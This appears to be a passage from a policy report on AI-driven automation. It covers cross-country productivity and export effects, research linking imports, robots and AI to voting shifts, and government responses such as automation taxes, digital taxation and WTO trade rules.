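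These obstacles seem to matter more than the mix of industries. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that if every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, even the countries that gain least would add about 0.7 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth, instead of about 0.1.

The gap between countries can widen even if every country becomes richer. A poor country would most likely become poorer through a fall in the price of its exports. Athey and Scott Morton point out that a technology that replaces labor around the world can reduce the value of labor-intensive exports, and so the income of the countries that sell them. Levy Yeyati cites earlier work by Alonso and colleagues (2022) and Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) on how automation can worsen developing countries' international position. Korinek and Stiglitz also point to the industrial revolution, when the countries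 that adopted new technology early pulled away from the rest.

In Levy Yeyati's model, once wages have reached the floor, a 1 percent fall in the price of Brazil's exports cuts both national income and paid hours by about 2.4 percent. The effect is this large because exporters produce less as well as earning less on each sale.

Exchange rates may also adjust less than usual. When a poor country's export industries become more productive, wages normally rise across the economy, which makes local services more expensive and raises the currency's value in real terms. Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to greatly raise productivity in services that countries do not trade, which would hold down their prices and weaken this mechanism.

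### What has no model yet combined?

| | Countries | Can paid work disappear? | What sets the price of AI? | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filippucci and colleagues | 76, linked by trade | No | Competition | Prices and quantities both adjust |
| Levy Yeyati | One at a time | Yes, once wages reach the floor | Bargaining with a foreign supplier | Any quantity at the world price |
| Montes-Rojas and colleagues | One | Hours can change, but nobody is unemployed | The world market | Any quantity at the world price |
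| Athey and Scott Morton (main model) | One | No, displaced workers move to other sectors | A foreign supplier with market power | None |

None of these models includes both many countries and unemployment. This matters for the Brazilian example, which assumes that Brazil can sell 31 percent more without lowering the world price. If Brazil, Mexico, India and Indonesia all tried to export more to pay for AI agents, they would compete with each other and prices would probably fall. Levy Yeyati tests lower export prices but assumes them rather than deriving them from what other countries do. Athey and Scott Morton leave a sudden loss of exports for future work, but expect that it would worsen the problems they describe.

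None of the four models has regions either. In a national model, growth at a carmaker near São Paulo makes up for lost accounting work in Recife, 2,000 kilometers away. The American evidence on Chinese imports suggests few of the accountants would move. Regional models exist for trade, such as the one Caliendo and colleagues used to study Chinese imports.

The models also treat time too simply to show slow adjustment. Filippucci and colleagues compare an economy before and after AI, as does Levy Yeyati, except in the extension on contract renewals. Montes-Rojas and colleagues follow the economy quarter by quarter, but in their model workers change sectors immediately and only investment takes time. A country could therefore gain over a decade, as the OECD model predicts, and still have fewer people in work for most of that decade.

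The gap is even wider for the Philippines, because Filippucci and colleagues publish results only for OECD and G20 countries, and the Philippines belongs to neither group. A useful model of the country would need to include how much foreign clients would cut their orders, how quickly support staff find other work, what that work pays, and what Philippine firms pay for their own AI agents.

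## How have voters reacted to trade, robots and AI?

Voters in places that lost jobs to Chinese imports moved toward nationalist and right-wing politicians in the United States, Britain and much of western Europe. Europeans who do the kind of work robots can do moved the same way, while Mexicans whose exports competed with goods made by American robots moved to the left. Many of these shifts were only a percentage point or two, which is still enough to decide a close election. Studies of AI's effect on voting contradict each other, partly because none identifies voters who have lost work to AI.

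### How did Chinese imports change American elections?

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (*Importing Political Polarization?*, 2020) compared US House elections from 2002 to 2016 in districts that faced more and less Chinese competition. They measured exposure by commuting zone, much as the studies of jobs did. Congressional districts cut across commuting zones, so the researchers divided the country into 3,772 pieces, each the part of one county that lies in one district, and assigned each piece its zone's exposure.

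Between 2002 and 2010, the chance of electing a Republican rose by 11.8 percentage points more in a district at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. But the Republican share of the vote did not rise more in exposed districts, and may have fallen a little. This can happen if the party gains votes in close districts and loses them in safe ones. Suppose a party wins 49 percent of the vote in one district and 70 percent in another, so it holds one seat. If it gains 3 points in the first and loses 7 in the second, its average share falls from 59.5 to 57.5 percent, but it wins both seats. The American results fit this pattern, though the estimates for each type of district are imprecise and the 11.8-point difference is only just statistically significant by the usual standard.

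The Republican gains appeared in 2010, years after most of the job losses began, and lasted through 2016. They went to the party's conservatives, mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. Exposure helped conservative Republicans in counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic whites, and liberal Democrats in the other counties. Between 2002 and 2010, campaign donations from the left grew by about 35 percent more in exposed districts and donations from the right by about 23 percent more, while donations from moderates did not clearly change.

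Presidential elections allow a cleaner comparison because every county chooses between the same candidates. The Republican share rose by about 0.9 points more in exposed counties between 2000 and 2008, and by about 1 point more between 2000 and 2016. Both estimates fall slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a related note, the same economists calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and so the presidency, if the China shock had been half as large. The calculation assumes the shock influenced the 2016 election only by changing how exposed counties voted, which they call a restrictive scenario. They describe their overall evidence as "strong though not definitive".

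The evidence on which party gained from import competition is mixed. Yi Che and colleagues found that Democrats gained votes for Congress in counties exposed to Chinese imports, and that exposure seemed to hurt Republican presidential candidates between 1992 and 2008. Demand for protection was more consistent than party choice. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found that members of Congress from exposed districts voted more often for protectionist trade bills regardless of party, and that the effect was about twice as large in competitive districts. Republican leaders had supported free trade since the 1950s, so for much of this period a voter who wanted tariffs had no obvious reason to choose a Republican. In 2016 the party's presidential candidate campaigned against trade deals.

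### Did Chinese imports help decide the Brexit referendum?

In June 2016, 51.9 percent of British voters chose to leave the European Union. In *Global Competition and Brexit*, Colantone and Stanig (2016) compared the Leave vote across regions that had faced different levels of Chinese competition between 1990 and 2007, using Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for that competition. One standard deviation more exposure raised the Leave share by about 2 percentage points.

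A uniform 2-point drop would have left the Leave side with 49.9 percent, but comparing regions cannot show whether Chinese imports decided the referendum because, as with the job losses, it cannot give a national total. It works better for explaining why regions differed. Good Authority's *Two weeks ago today, Britain voted to leave the European Union. Why?* gives the example of Merseyside, where 49 percent voted Leave, and a group of counties in the West Midlands, where 57 percent did. The difference in Chinese competition explains at least 3 of the 8 points between them.

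Immigration dominated the Brexit campaign, and polls found that about 80 percent of likely Leave voters expected Brexit to reduce it. However, Colantone and Stanig found that regions with more immigrants, or more recent arrivals, were no more likely to vote Leave. In the version published in 2018, they did find a link for one group, immigrants from countries that had recently joined the European Union. In survey data from just before the vote, people with negative attitudes to immigration were far more likely to choose Leave. These attitudes were more negative in regions with more competition from Chinese imports, but had no clear relation to the number of immigrants living there.

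Colantone and Stanig found a similar pattern across western Europe in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2017). In 76 national elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007, regions more exposed to Chinese imports shifted toward nationalist parties, toward the right in general and toward the radical right in particular. The researchers measured exposure in each of 198 regions as the growth in Chinese imports per worker over the two years before an election. They compared regions only within the same country and election, so a popular prime minister or a national recession cannot explain the results.

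Their measure of nationalism comes from party manifestos, which researchers code sentence by sentence. A party scores higher if it praises the national way of life, traditional morality or law and order, and lower if it praises multiculturalism. An election result can therefore become more nationalist because voters switch parties or because a popular party changes its program. The radical right's vote share depends only on votes, so a rise in it does not have this ambiguity.

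### Did robots have the same effect?

Massimo Anelli joined Colantone and Stanig to study robots, and they faced a problem that trade studies mostly avoid. A man who lost his factory job to a robot in 2005 and now drives a van looks unexposed if researchers go by his current job. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done before robots spread. In simplified form, a person's exposure is

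*V* = *R* × Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ is the probability that someone of the same age, sex and education, in the same region, would once have worked in occupation *j*. The score *a*ⱼ measures how easily machines can do the work of that occupation, and *R* is how fast the country was adding robots at the time.

Suppose a young man in northern Italy without a degree would once have had a 60 percent chance of operating a machine, which scores 0.8, and a 40 percent chance of driving, which scores 0.2. His weighted sum is 0.56. If a graduate's sum is 0.10, the man is more than five times as exposed in any given year, and both become more exposed when Italian companies buy robots faster. The measure also covers young people who never found the factory job that someone like them would have had a generation earlier. This makes it useful for thinking about AI, whose clearest effect so far is on hiring.

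In surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, people at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers teach. This is a large difference, since average support for the radical right in the data was only about 5 percent. In northern France in 2002, the gap between the most and least exposed people reached 6.5 points. *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds* (Dolan, 2022) reports that exposure also raised support for the radical left, but by much less.

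These estimates deserve some caution, because the measure of exposure to robots uses age, sex and education, and less educated men might favor the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. The pace of robot adoption helps separate the effect of robots from those other reasons, since men of the same age and education are more exposed in a country and year with more new robots. An earlier version, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), also used robot adoption in other countries as an instrument. The 2021 result holds after adjusting for hostility to immigrants, worries about status, traditional values and globalization. Even so, Stanig told Dolan that nobody should read the study as showing that economic distress is the only or main cause of the radical right's success.

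### Why would lost work move people to the right?

Many people who lost out from trade or robots want more redistribution. Many also vote for the right, even though their income gives them a reason to vote for parties that promise redistribution. Colantone and Stanig suggest that such promises stopped being believable. After the Second World War, western governments in effect offered workers a generous welfare state in return for accepting open trade. As companies became freer to move money to countries with low taxes, that welfare state became harder to pay for. Workers who no longer expect compensation may prefer a party that promises to keep imports out.

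Many radical-right parties combined this promise with lower taxes and nationalism, which Colantone and Stanig call economic nationalism. Tariffs appealed to factory workers and tax cuts to the middle class. Italy's Northern League had the most protectionist platform of all the parties Colantone and Stanig examined, in 2008.

Loss of income also doesn't explain why so many people with safe jobs voted as their neighbors did. In Britain, exposure to Chinese imports moved service workers about as much as everyone else, although they didn't compete with Chinese factories. The exception was retired people, who seemed unaffected. In western Europe the effect was also similar across occupations, including public employees. People appear to judge the economy as much by what happens around them, such as shops closing or children moving away, as by their own pay.

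In rich countries, the politics of AI could be quite different from the politics of trade. Autor and colleagues suggest that Chinese imports had such strong political effects because the losses fell on an easily identified group of people and places, whereas earlier technology affected rich cities as well as factory towns. Jobs exposed to AI are spread more evenly across the US, so few Americans would see their whole town decline, while many more people might in Manila or Bengaluru.

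Status is harder to measure than income or local decline. A clerk who becomes a delivery driver may earn nearly as much but lose a job that family and friends respected. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only about a quarter of the workers valued their job mainly for pay and benefits. About a third mainly valued the work itself, nearly a quarter valued the company of others, and 17 percent valued recognition and prestige. One in five said they would not give up their job even for a guaranteed income 20 percent higher than their salary.

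Jacobs found that, of these groups, people who worked mainly for money were generally the most negative about AI's political effects and the keenest to tear down existing institutions. But in the other three groups, expecting AI to harm jobs in one's industry was associated with a larger increase in political pessimism and in the belief that the system is rigged. This fits the idea that people react politically to losing more than income, but it does not prove it, because people who already distrust politics may also expect the worst from AI. Jacobs works at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, which supported the survey.

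Distrust seems to be both a result of economic loss and a reason to vote for outsiders. Anelli and colleagues found that people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The 2019 version of their paper also found that these people felt less able to influence politics. Weaker unions may contribute to this, since unions once told many factory workers whom to blame and whom to vote for. A study that Anelli co-wrote found that union membership fell in western European regions more exposed to robots, mainly because employment moved to industries where union membership had always been lower.

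The evidence is not good enough to say how much each of these mechanisms matters. Autor and colleagues could not separate competition for public money from a stronger sense of racial or ethnic identity, because either could lead white and non-white voters to react to the same shock in opposite directions. They suspect that identity and political opportunism reinforce each other, because economic losses make people think of themselves more as members of a group and politicians then inflame the issues that divide the groups.

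### Whom do people blame when a machine does their work?

Workers who lose out to machines mostly blame trade and immigrants. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) cites the political scientist Nicole Wu's finding that this blame sustains support for economic nationalism. It also reports that studies of robots and of AI have found little sign of anger at the machines themselves. Andrew Yang centered his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on jobs lost to technology, but he won few voters.

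In an experiment, the economists Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik told Americans about layoffs with different causes and asked how the government should respond. Demand for import protection rose even when the cause was new technology. It rose more when the company had moved the work abroad, and most when the work had gone to a poorer country. The experiment predates generative AI, but people now face the same question about AI layoffs. When an American company hands its payroll work to an AI agent, some of its former staff may believe the work was moved to India.

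People probably blame foreigners partly because politicians propose policies against them. A candidate can promise to tax imports or deport immigrants, but no major party has promised to remove robots from factories. Antoniades and colleagues cite research by Shir Raviv, who found that politicians and other prominent people rarely talked about unemployment after ChatGPT's release. If they discussed it more, voters might blame AI more often than they blamed robots.

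Voters who blame foreign workers for jobs lost to AI could cause more job losses abroad. If American office workers lose jobs to AI and vote for taxes on outsourcing, contractors in Manila would lose clients that AI had not yet taken from them. The office workers would get few of their jobs back, because companies could replace the contractors with AI agents.

### How did Mexicans vote after American robots arrived?

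Research on rich countries covers voters affected by changes at their own employers or foreign rivals. Boix and colleagues, who linked American robots to organized crime in Mexico, also studied how those robots affected Mexican elections, using Faber's measure of each area's exposure. In the 2024 presidential election, Claudia Sheinbaum of the left-wing populist party Morena did better in the more exposed areas, while the candidates of the right and center did worse.

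The effect was small. One standard deviation more exposure raised Sheinbaum's share by a little under one percentage point, in an election she won by more than 30 points. Boix and colleagues found similar results for 2018, when Morena's founder, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, won the presidency. They prefer the 2024 figures because Morena was in power by then, whereas many Mexicans in 2018 may simply have been voting against the governing party.

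There are three proposed reasons why exposed Mexicans turned left when exposed Europeans turned right. The left in Latin America had a long populist tradition, whereas in Europe the moderate left and right both supported open markets, which made room for the far right. Mexico also sends more migrants abroad than it receives, so a campaign against immigration would have made little sense. And many Mexicans work informally, which makes direct payments and higher minimum wages attractive.

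These reasons are plausible, but the link to robots is less certain than the link between Chinese imports and voting in rich countries. Exposure is concentrated in northern cities such as Ciudad Juárez, Tijuana and Reynosa. Morena's government created a special economic zone along the northern border, and voters there may have rewarded the party for it. The comparison adjusts for eight broad regions, but one region can include both a border city and a town farther south. Crime is another possible explanation. López Obrador promised to reduce corruption and violence as well as poverty, so a homicide wave in an exposed city could have won votes for Morena even among people who never worked in an export plant.

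Boix and colleagues cite research by Rettl on Brazil, where falling exports cost the left-wing Workers' Party support because people turned to evangelical churches for help instead of to the state. So Filipinos who lost call center jobs would not necessarily vote as Mexicans did. Their reaction would probably depend on which politicians offered them something, and on whether they blamed American clients, AI companies or their own government.

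### Why do the studies of AI disagree?

Four studies relate AI to votes or party preferences, and they point in three different directions.

| Study | What counts as exposure to AI | Where and when | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antoniades and colleagues | Growth in local job openings that require AI skills | US counties, 2020 to 2024 | Democrats |
| Lall | How much AI could affect a person's occupation | Western Europe | Mainstream right |
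| *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* | Overlap between patents and an occupation's tasks | 26 European countries, 2016 to 2022 | Radical right |
| Knotz | Whether people expect a machine or AI to replace them | 27 countries, late 2022 | Populist right |

Antoniades and colleagues studied the 2020 and 2024 American presidential elections, using millions of job postings to measure AI jobs' share of the demand for workers in each county. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 points, and by about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas. Moderate voters accounted for most of the gain, and they also reported a better local economy. Highly educated people, who tend to vote Democratic, also seem to have moved to counties with more AI jobs.

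The study therefore describes places where AI created work and offers very little evidence of what voters do when AI takes work away. Antoniades and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale displacement has not happened. The effect is also suspiciously large. One standard deviation is an increase of only about 0.1 percentage points in the share of openings that are AI jobs, or some ten jobs in a county with 10,000 openings. Such a county would usually have well over 100,000 voters, so 3.4 points means thousands of votes. Ten jobs cannot have changed that many minds, so it is more likely that AI jobs appeared in places that were already doing well for other reasons. The researchers report that their results hold after adjusting for robots, imports, the pandemic and broad local economic changes, but a general boom in places with many graduates is hard to adjust for completely.

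Democrats may also have gained because Joe Biden was president during the AI boom, and voters who are doing well often reward the president's party. If that was the main reason, the same boom under a Republican president would help Republicans. Only the effect of graduates moving in would still help Democrats.

Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI are less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Many of these people expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. A lawyer who expects to handle twice as many cases has little reason to want higher taxes or to support the populist right, which has become more favorable to welfare spending. Because these preferences depend on what people think AI will do to their careers,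 they could change quickly if those expectations turn out to be wrong.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* also measures exposure by occupation but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the radical right. It links exposure to more support for radical-right parties and suggests this is because exposed workers blame migration and trust politics less.

Differences between the two studies could explain this conflict. Scores based on patents may rank occupations differently from other measures of what AI can do. The 26 countries must include several in eastern Europe, where the parties and the kinds of jobs are different. The survey data end in 2022, and most of the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. Few workers can have been reacting to generative AI then, so the results may reflect what older software had already done to the same occupations,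 such as clerical work, which had been disappearing for decades.

Knotz (2025), in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, uses a survey that ended just before ChatGPT's release. It asked people directly how likely it was that a robot, software, an algorithm or AI would replace them within five years. Graduates who thought this likely were more inclined to support populist right-wing parties and less inclined to support the left. Their wish for more social protection explained only a small part of the difference, so Knotz suspects that feeling threatened makes people more authoritarian.

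Knotz and Lall can both be right, because people can work in an exposed occupation without feeling replaceable. A translator and a consultant might have similar exposure scores in 2026, even though the translator has lost clients and the consultant has gained them. An average of the two groups will mostly reflect the more common experience, which so far is probably the consultant's. If displacement spread, more workers in exposed occupations would resemble the graduates in Knotz's survey who felt replaceable. But politics can also shape fear, since supporters of populist parties may already be more pessimistic about their future.

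Survey experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about AI. According to Antoniades and colleagues, recent experiments by Magistro and colleagues and by Borwein and colleagues suggest that some workers feel economically insecure because of AI, while work by Menon and Zhang finds no general backlash against it. But many of these experiments ask people to imagine losing their jobs, and Chaudoin and Mangini found that answers depend heavily on how the researchers describe the loss. Reading about AI layoffs is also different from actually losing income, status or colleagues.

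The people who lose from AI may also differ from those who lost from trade. So far the main losers seem to be young people looking for a first job, and Antoniades and colleagues cite research by Inglese suggesting that AI, if anything, moves young people's political preferences left. Young graduates in cities already lean left, and most have never had a job they could lose and feel nostalgic about. If layoffs later reached accountants and managers in their fifties, the political reaction could be much more like the one to Chinese imports.

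A better study would follow the same people over several years, recording when their employer began to use AI, what happened to their hours and pay, whom they blamed and how they voted. Denmark's registers already record wages and could be matched to political surveys. In the Philippines and India, researchers would also need to know which foreign clients had adopted AI, because many workers who lost a contract would have no way of knowing why.

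## Which responses need agreement between governments?

A government can retrain workers, support their incomes and help hard-hit regions without anyone else's agreement. It can also slow the spread of AI, tax AI companies or restrict foreign AI services on its own, but customers and profits may then move to countries that don't. The Philippines also faces the problem that most of the money that could compensate its displaced support staff is in the United States.

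| Response | What can go wrong if one country acts alone |
|---|---|
| Retraining, income support, regional aid | Little, if the country can pay for it |
| Slowing the adoption of AI | Local firms lose customers to faster adopters abroad |
| Taxing the profits of AI companies | The companies earn or report the profits elsewhere |
| Restricting foreign AI services | Local users pay more, and trading partners may retaliate |
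| Compensating countries that lose work | Other countries that gained leave it to pay |

### What can a country do alone?

Even a poorer country may be able to afford income support for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Suppose AI eliminates 300,000 of the 1.9 million outsourcing jobs in the Philippines. Paying each displaced worker $3,000 a year would cost the government $900 million, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. But the industry earns about $21,000 per worker, so the country would also lose about $6.3 billion a year in exports, or roughly 1.3 percent of GDP, most of which the government could not replace.

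Support for displaced workers also reduces the problem that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe, in which each firm ignores the sales its rivals lose when it lays people off. Workers keep spending if they quickly find new jobs or have wage insurance, which tops up their pay if the new job pays less. A universal basic income has no such effect in their model, because it goes to everyone and each layoff still reduces spending by as much as before. A tax on profits doesn't change firms' decisions either, because the amount of automation that earns a firm the most before tax also earns it the most after tax.

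Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the problem. The tax should equal the sales that rivals lose, which is λ(1 − η)*w*(1 − 1/*N*), where λ is the share of their income that workers spend in the industry, η is the share of lost wages they recover, *w* is the wage and *N* is the number of firms. If there are many firms, λ is 50 percent and η is 30 percent, the tax is 35 percent of the wage. If retraining and wage insurance raised η to 70 percent, the tax would fall to 15 percent.

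### When would governments have to agree to slow automation?

Firms face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Suppose two firms can each save $80 by automating, but each firm that automates lays off workers who then spend $100 less, and the two firms share that loss equally. A firm that automates alone gains $30 and its rival loses $50. If both automate, each saves $80 and loses $100 in sales, so both are $20 worse off than if neither had. Each firm still automates, because it does $30 better that way whatever the other does.

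This reasoning is much weaker for countries, which bear most of the lost spending themselves. If automation saves a country $80 but cuts displaced workers' spending by $100, 10 percent of which would have gone to imports, the country loses $90 in domestic sales. It therefore has reason to slow down without any agreement. If the savings exceed $100, both countries gain from automating. Only savings between $90 and $100 create a dilemma, because each country gains by automating alone but both lose if both automate. This range is wider for small countries that import a lot.

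Competing for customers makes countries more likely to get stuck automating too fast. Suppose countries A and B sell similar services to the rest of the world. In this invented example, automating fast adds 4 percent to a country's income over a decade, but long unemployment and lost skills reduce it by 5 percent. The country could avoid most of that loss by giving people time to retrain or retire. If only one country automates fast, it also takes customers worth 3 percent of income from the other. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with both going slowly.

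| | B goes slowly | B automates fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | A 0, B 0 | A −3, B +2 |
| A automates fast | A +2, B −3 | A −1, B −1 |

A and B each do better by automating fast, whatever the other does. When both do so, both end up 1 percent worse off, so both would benefit from a binding agreement to go slowly. They need no agreement if the job losses cost only 2 percent of income, because both then gain 2 percent by automating fast. They also need none if the losses cost 8 percent, because each country then does better by going slowly even if the other doesn't.

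The OECD's trade model allows a rough estimate of when Britain would benefit from an agreement to hold back AI. In the model's central scenario, AI adds about 8 percent to British income over a decade. If Britain were the only country not to adopt AI, lost competitiveness would reduce its income by about 2 percent. An agreement would therefore help Britain only if fast automation caused damage worth between 8 and 10 percent of national income. If wages make up 60 percent of income, damage of 8 percent is like permanently losing about 13 percent of all jobs. Smaller job losses would justify an agreement for a government that cares more about a laid-off worker's lost dollar than a shareholder's extra dollar. The damage economists have measured so far is far smaller.

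The main objection to slowing adoption is that it gives up large gains and hands markets to competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas partly concede the first point. They acknowledge that they understate the benefit to customers when AI produces more per task, because they measure welfare in money rather than in the goods it buys. Their results also support reducing automation rather than stopping it. They cite Guerreiro and colleagues, who find that the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and young people choose other occupations.

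Even if governments wanted an agreement, a partial one would achieve little. Suppose five of ten equal competitors agree to limit automation to the rate that is best for the five together. In the model, they cut their excess automation by about 44 percent, but the other five don't change theirs, so the total excess falls by only about 22 percent. The prospects for an agreement are a little better among governments than among companies, because a few large countries are home to most of the leading AI companies. Governments can also demand payroll and purchasing records that rival companies would never show each other. But a government cannot audit companies in another country, and no higher authority can punish a government that breaks the agreement.

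Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that taxing automation in only one country could push it offshore. An American retailer could avoid the tax on its AI customer support agent by hiring a Manila firm that uses the same agent. The researchers suggest a charge at the border, like those on the carbon emitted in making imported goods. An inspector can measure emissions at a steel plant, but to charge for automated customer support, officials would have to know how many of the Manila firm's tickets a person answered.

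### Where do governments tax the profits from AI?

European governments depend heavily on taxing work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) calculates that taxes and social contributions take 37 percent of labor income in the European Union, while taxes take 19.6 percent of capital income. Suppose a firm in Lisbon replaces a clerk who costs €20,000 a year with an AI agent that costs €8,000, half of which is profit for an American supplier. At the EU's average rates, the government loses €7,400 in taxes on the clerk's work and collects about €2,400 on the €12,000 that the firm saves. Until the clerk finds another job, the government is about €5,000 a year worse off.

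Taxing the supplier's €4,000 profit at the same rate would recover about €800 of this. Portugal usually can't tax that profit, because most tax treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there.

Bastani and colleagues estimate how such shifts would affect public budgets. In their main scenario, machines take over another 5 percent of tasks in private industry and 2.5 percent in public services. The economy grows by 12 percent, yet the budget deficit rises by 0.87 percentage points of value added, because income shifts from wages to less heavily taxed capital and people want more health care and education as they become richer. If governments kept public services at their current level, the deficit would fall by 1.54 points instead. The increase in the main scenario ranges from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia,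 mostly because Slovakia taxes labor much more heavily than capital.

All this assumes that Europeans own the machines. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, the deficit rises by 2.9 points when governments tax capital income where the owners live, but by only 0.8 points when they tax it where firms use the capital. The right to tax that income is then worth about 2 percent of value added a year, more than twice the original increase in the deficit. The calculation leaves out the possibility that foreign owners would demand higher returns to make up for the tax.

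The scenario is not a forecast, and its 5-point shift is about as large as the fall in labor's share of corporate income worldwide between 1975 and 2012. Everyone in the model stays employed, so it understates the cost to governments. But it also assumes that pensions and other benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only with prices, governments would save about 2 points, more than enough to cover the increase of 0.87.

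The global minimum tax would not help Portugal much. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinationals should pay at least 15 percent on their profits. This makes tax havens less attractive, but the additional revenue normally goes to the low-tax country or to the country where the company has its headquarters. In January 2026, the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main cross-border parts of the tax, though a country can still charge the minimum on profits earned within its own borders. Another part of the 2021 plan would let countries tax some of the profits that the largest companies make from local customers, but it requires a treaty that has not taken effect.

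Some governments tax the revenue of digital companies instead. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019 and Britain a 2 percent tax in 2020. Both were designed for businesses such as online advertising and marketplaces, so they would mostly not cover subscriptions to AI agents. The United States considers these taxes discrimination against its companies. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, days after the United States broke off trade talks over it, and India abolished its levy on online advertising the same year.

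Governments could also tax computing power or the use of AI agents. A tax on data centers is easy to collect, but companies can build the next one elsewhere, and countries without data centers would get nothing. A tax on the agents that local firms use would be harder to avoid by moving, because it would depend on where the customer is. If Portugal charged €2,000 a year for the agent in Lisbon, the firm would still save €10,000, and a supplier with little competition might absorb part of the tax to keep the customer. Ordinary value added tax doesn't have this effect, because firms can deduct what they pay on their purchases. Exporters' foreign rivals would pay no such tax, so a country acting alone would probably exempt its exporters and lose much of the revenue.

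### Should trade rules let countries protect jobs from AI?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sets rules for trade among its 166 members. In *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO*, an essay in the Yale Journal of International Law, Chen (2025) argues that governments facing large job losses will restrict foreign AI whether or not these rules allow it. Chen thinks it would be better for governments to agree in advance on when they may do so.

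The WTO's rules on services predate AI agents. Each member listed the services it would open to foreign suppliers, and in a dispute over online gambling a WTO panel decided that such a promise covers every means of delivery unless the list says otherwise. A country that opened its call center market to foreign suppliers may therefore have also opened it to foreign AI agents.

Chen gives the example of a government that requires a person to handle every customer call and allows AI only as an assistant. A country whose companies sell fully automated agents could complain that the rule discriminates against them. The outcome would depend on whether the human and automated services are "like" each other, which WTO panels judge mainly by whether they compete. This test could weaken the government's defense, because the rule is meant to protect call center workers from competition with AI agents.

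WTO members can impose a safeguard, a temporary limit on imports of a product, if a sudden surge seriously harms the domestic industry that makes it. They were supposed to negotiate one for services too, but have never agreed on it. The safeguard for goods would rarely suit job losses caused by AI, because it covers one product at a time and officials must consider sales, output and profits as well as jobs. For example, an industry that automates may make record profits after cutting half its workforce. Countries hurt by a safeguard can also ask for compensation, which a small economy may struggle to provide.

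Chen proposes three main changes:

- WTO members would declare that AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them are not "like" services, so that governments could treat them differently.
- A new safeguard would cover goods and services across many industries, and actual or threatened job loss would be enough to use it. Developing countries would not have to pay compensation.
- Governments could freely subsidize retraining and AI that assists workers, but would face limits on subsidies for AI that replaces them, and would have to report their AI subsidies.

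The first change would be hard to apply because the same agent can either assist a worker or act without her. For example, an agent that drafts replies for a support worker can send them without her once someone changes a setting. The limits on subsidies would fill a gap, since existing WTO subsidy rules cover goods but not most support for software and AI services.

The safeguard would do little for the Philippines. When an American retailer replaces its Manila contractor with an American AI agent, the Philippines loses an export but gains no import that it could restrict. The safeguard could help if Philippine banks bought foreign agents and laid off their own staff. But it could also hurt the Philippines. One of Chen's examples of a shock is a surge of AI-enabled outsourcing that replaces domestic service providers, so American officials could use the safeguard to restrict contractors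 in Manila or Bengaluru whose staff use AI to win more work.

Chen cites critics of a services safeguard who say that governments already have enough freedom. Governments can leave sensitive services off their lists of commitments, regulate them, or invoke exceptions such as the one for countries with serious balance-of-payments problems. Chen replies that old commitments already cover AI and that the exceptions were not written for job losses. The balance-of-payments exception might still suit India or the Philippines if lost service exports led to a currency crisis.

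Critics also argue that retraining, welfare and taxes can deal with the job losses without new trade rules. Chen accepts that these are necessary but doubts that governments will stop there. A stronger argument for free trade is that a moderate duty is a poor way to protect jobs, though it is a reasonable way to raise money. The firm in São Paulo that can replace a $12,000 clerk with a $4,000 foreign agent would still do so under a 50 percent duty, which would raise the agent's cost to $6,000. Brazil would have to charge more than 200 percent to save the job, and local firms and their customers would pay for it.

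### Can countries now put duties on foreign AI?

WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, and kept renewing the promise, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). The promise lapsed at the end of March 2026, when trade ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to extend it.

The US trade representative's office says in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) that 164 members had agreed to extend the ban on e-commerce tariffs to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the deal. Bloomberg Law's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) attributes the failure to a dispute over the length of the extension. Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO talks in Yaounde ends in failure with no significant deals* reports that the ban had lapsed once before,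 in 1999, and that members restored it two years later. This time they had not restored it by early October, when the WTO's General Council met and made no decision, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

Many countries still can't charge these duties on one another, because 67 WTO members are applying a separate agreement on electronic commerce. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* notes that the agreement includes its own ban. PwC (2026) put these members' share of global trade at about 70 percent. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan question the agreement's standing within the WTO. Icso (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the Chamber's push for a permanent ban covering all WTO members.

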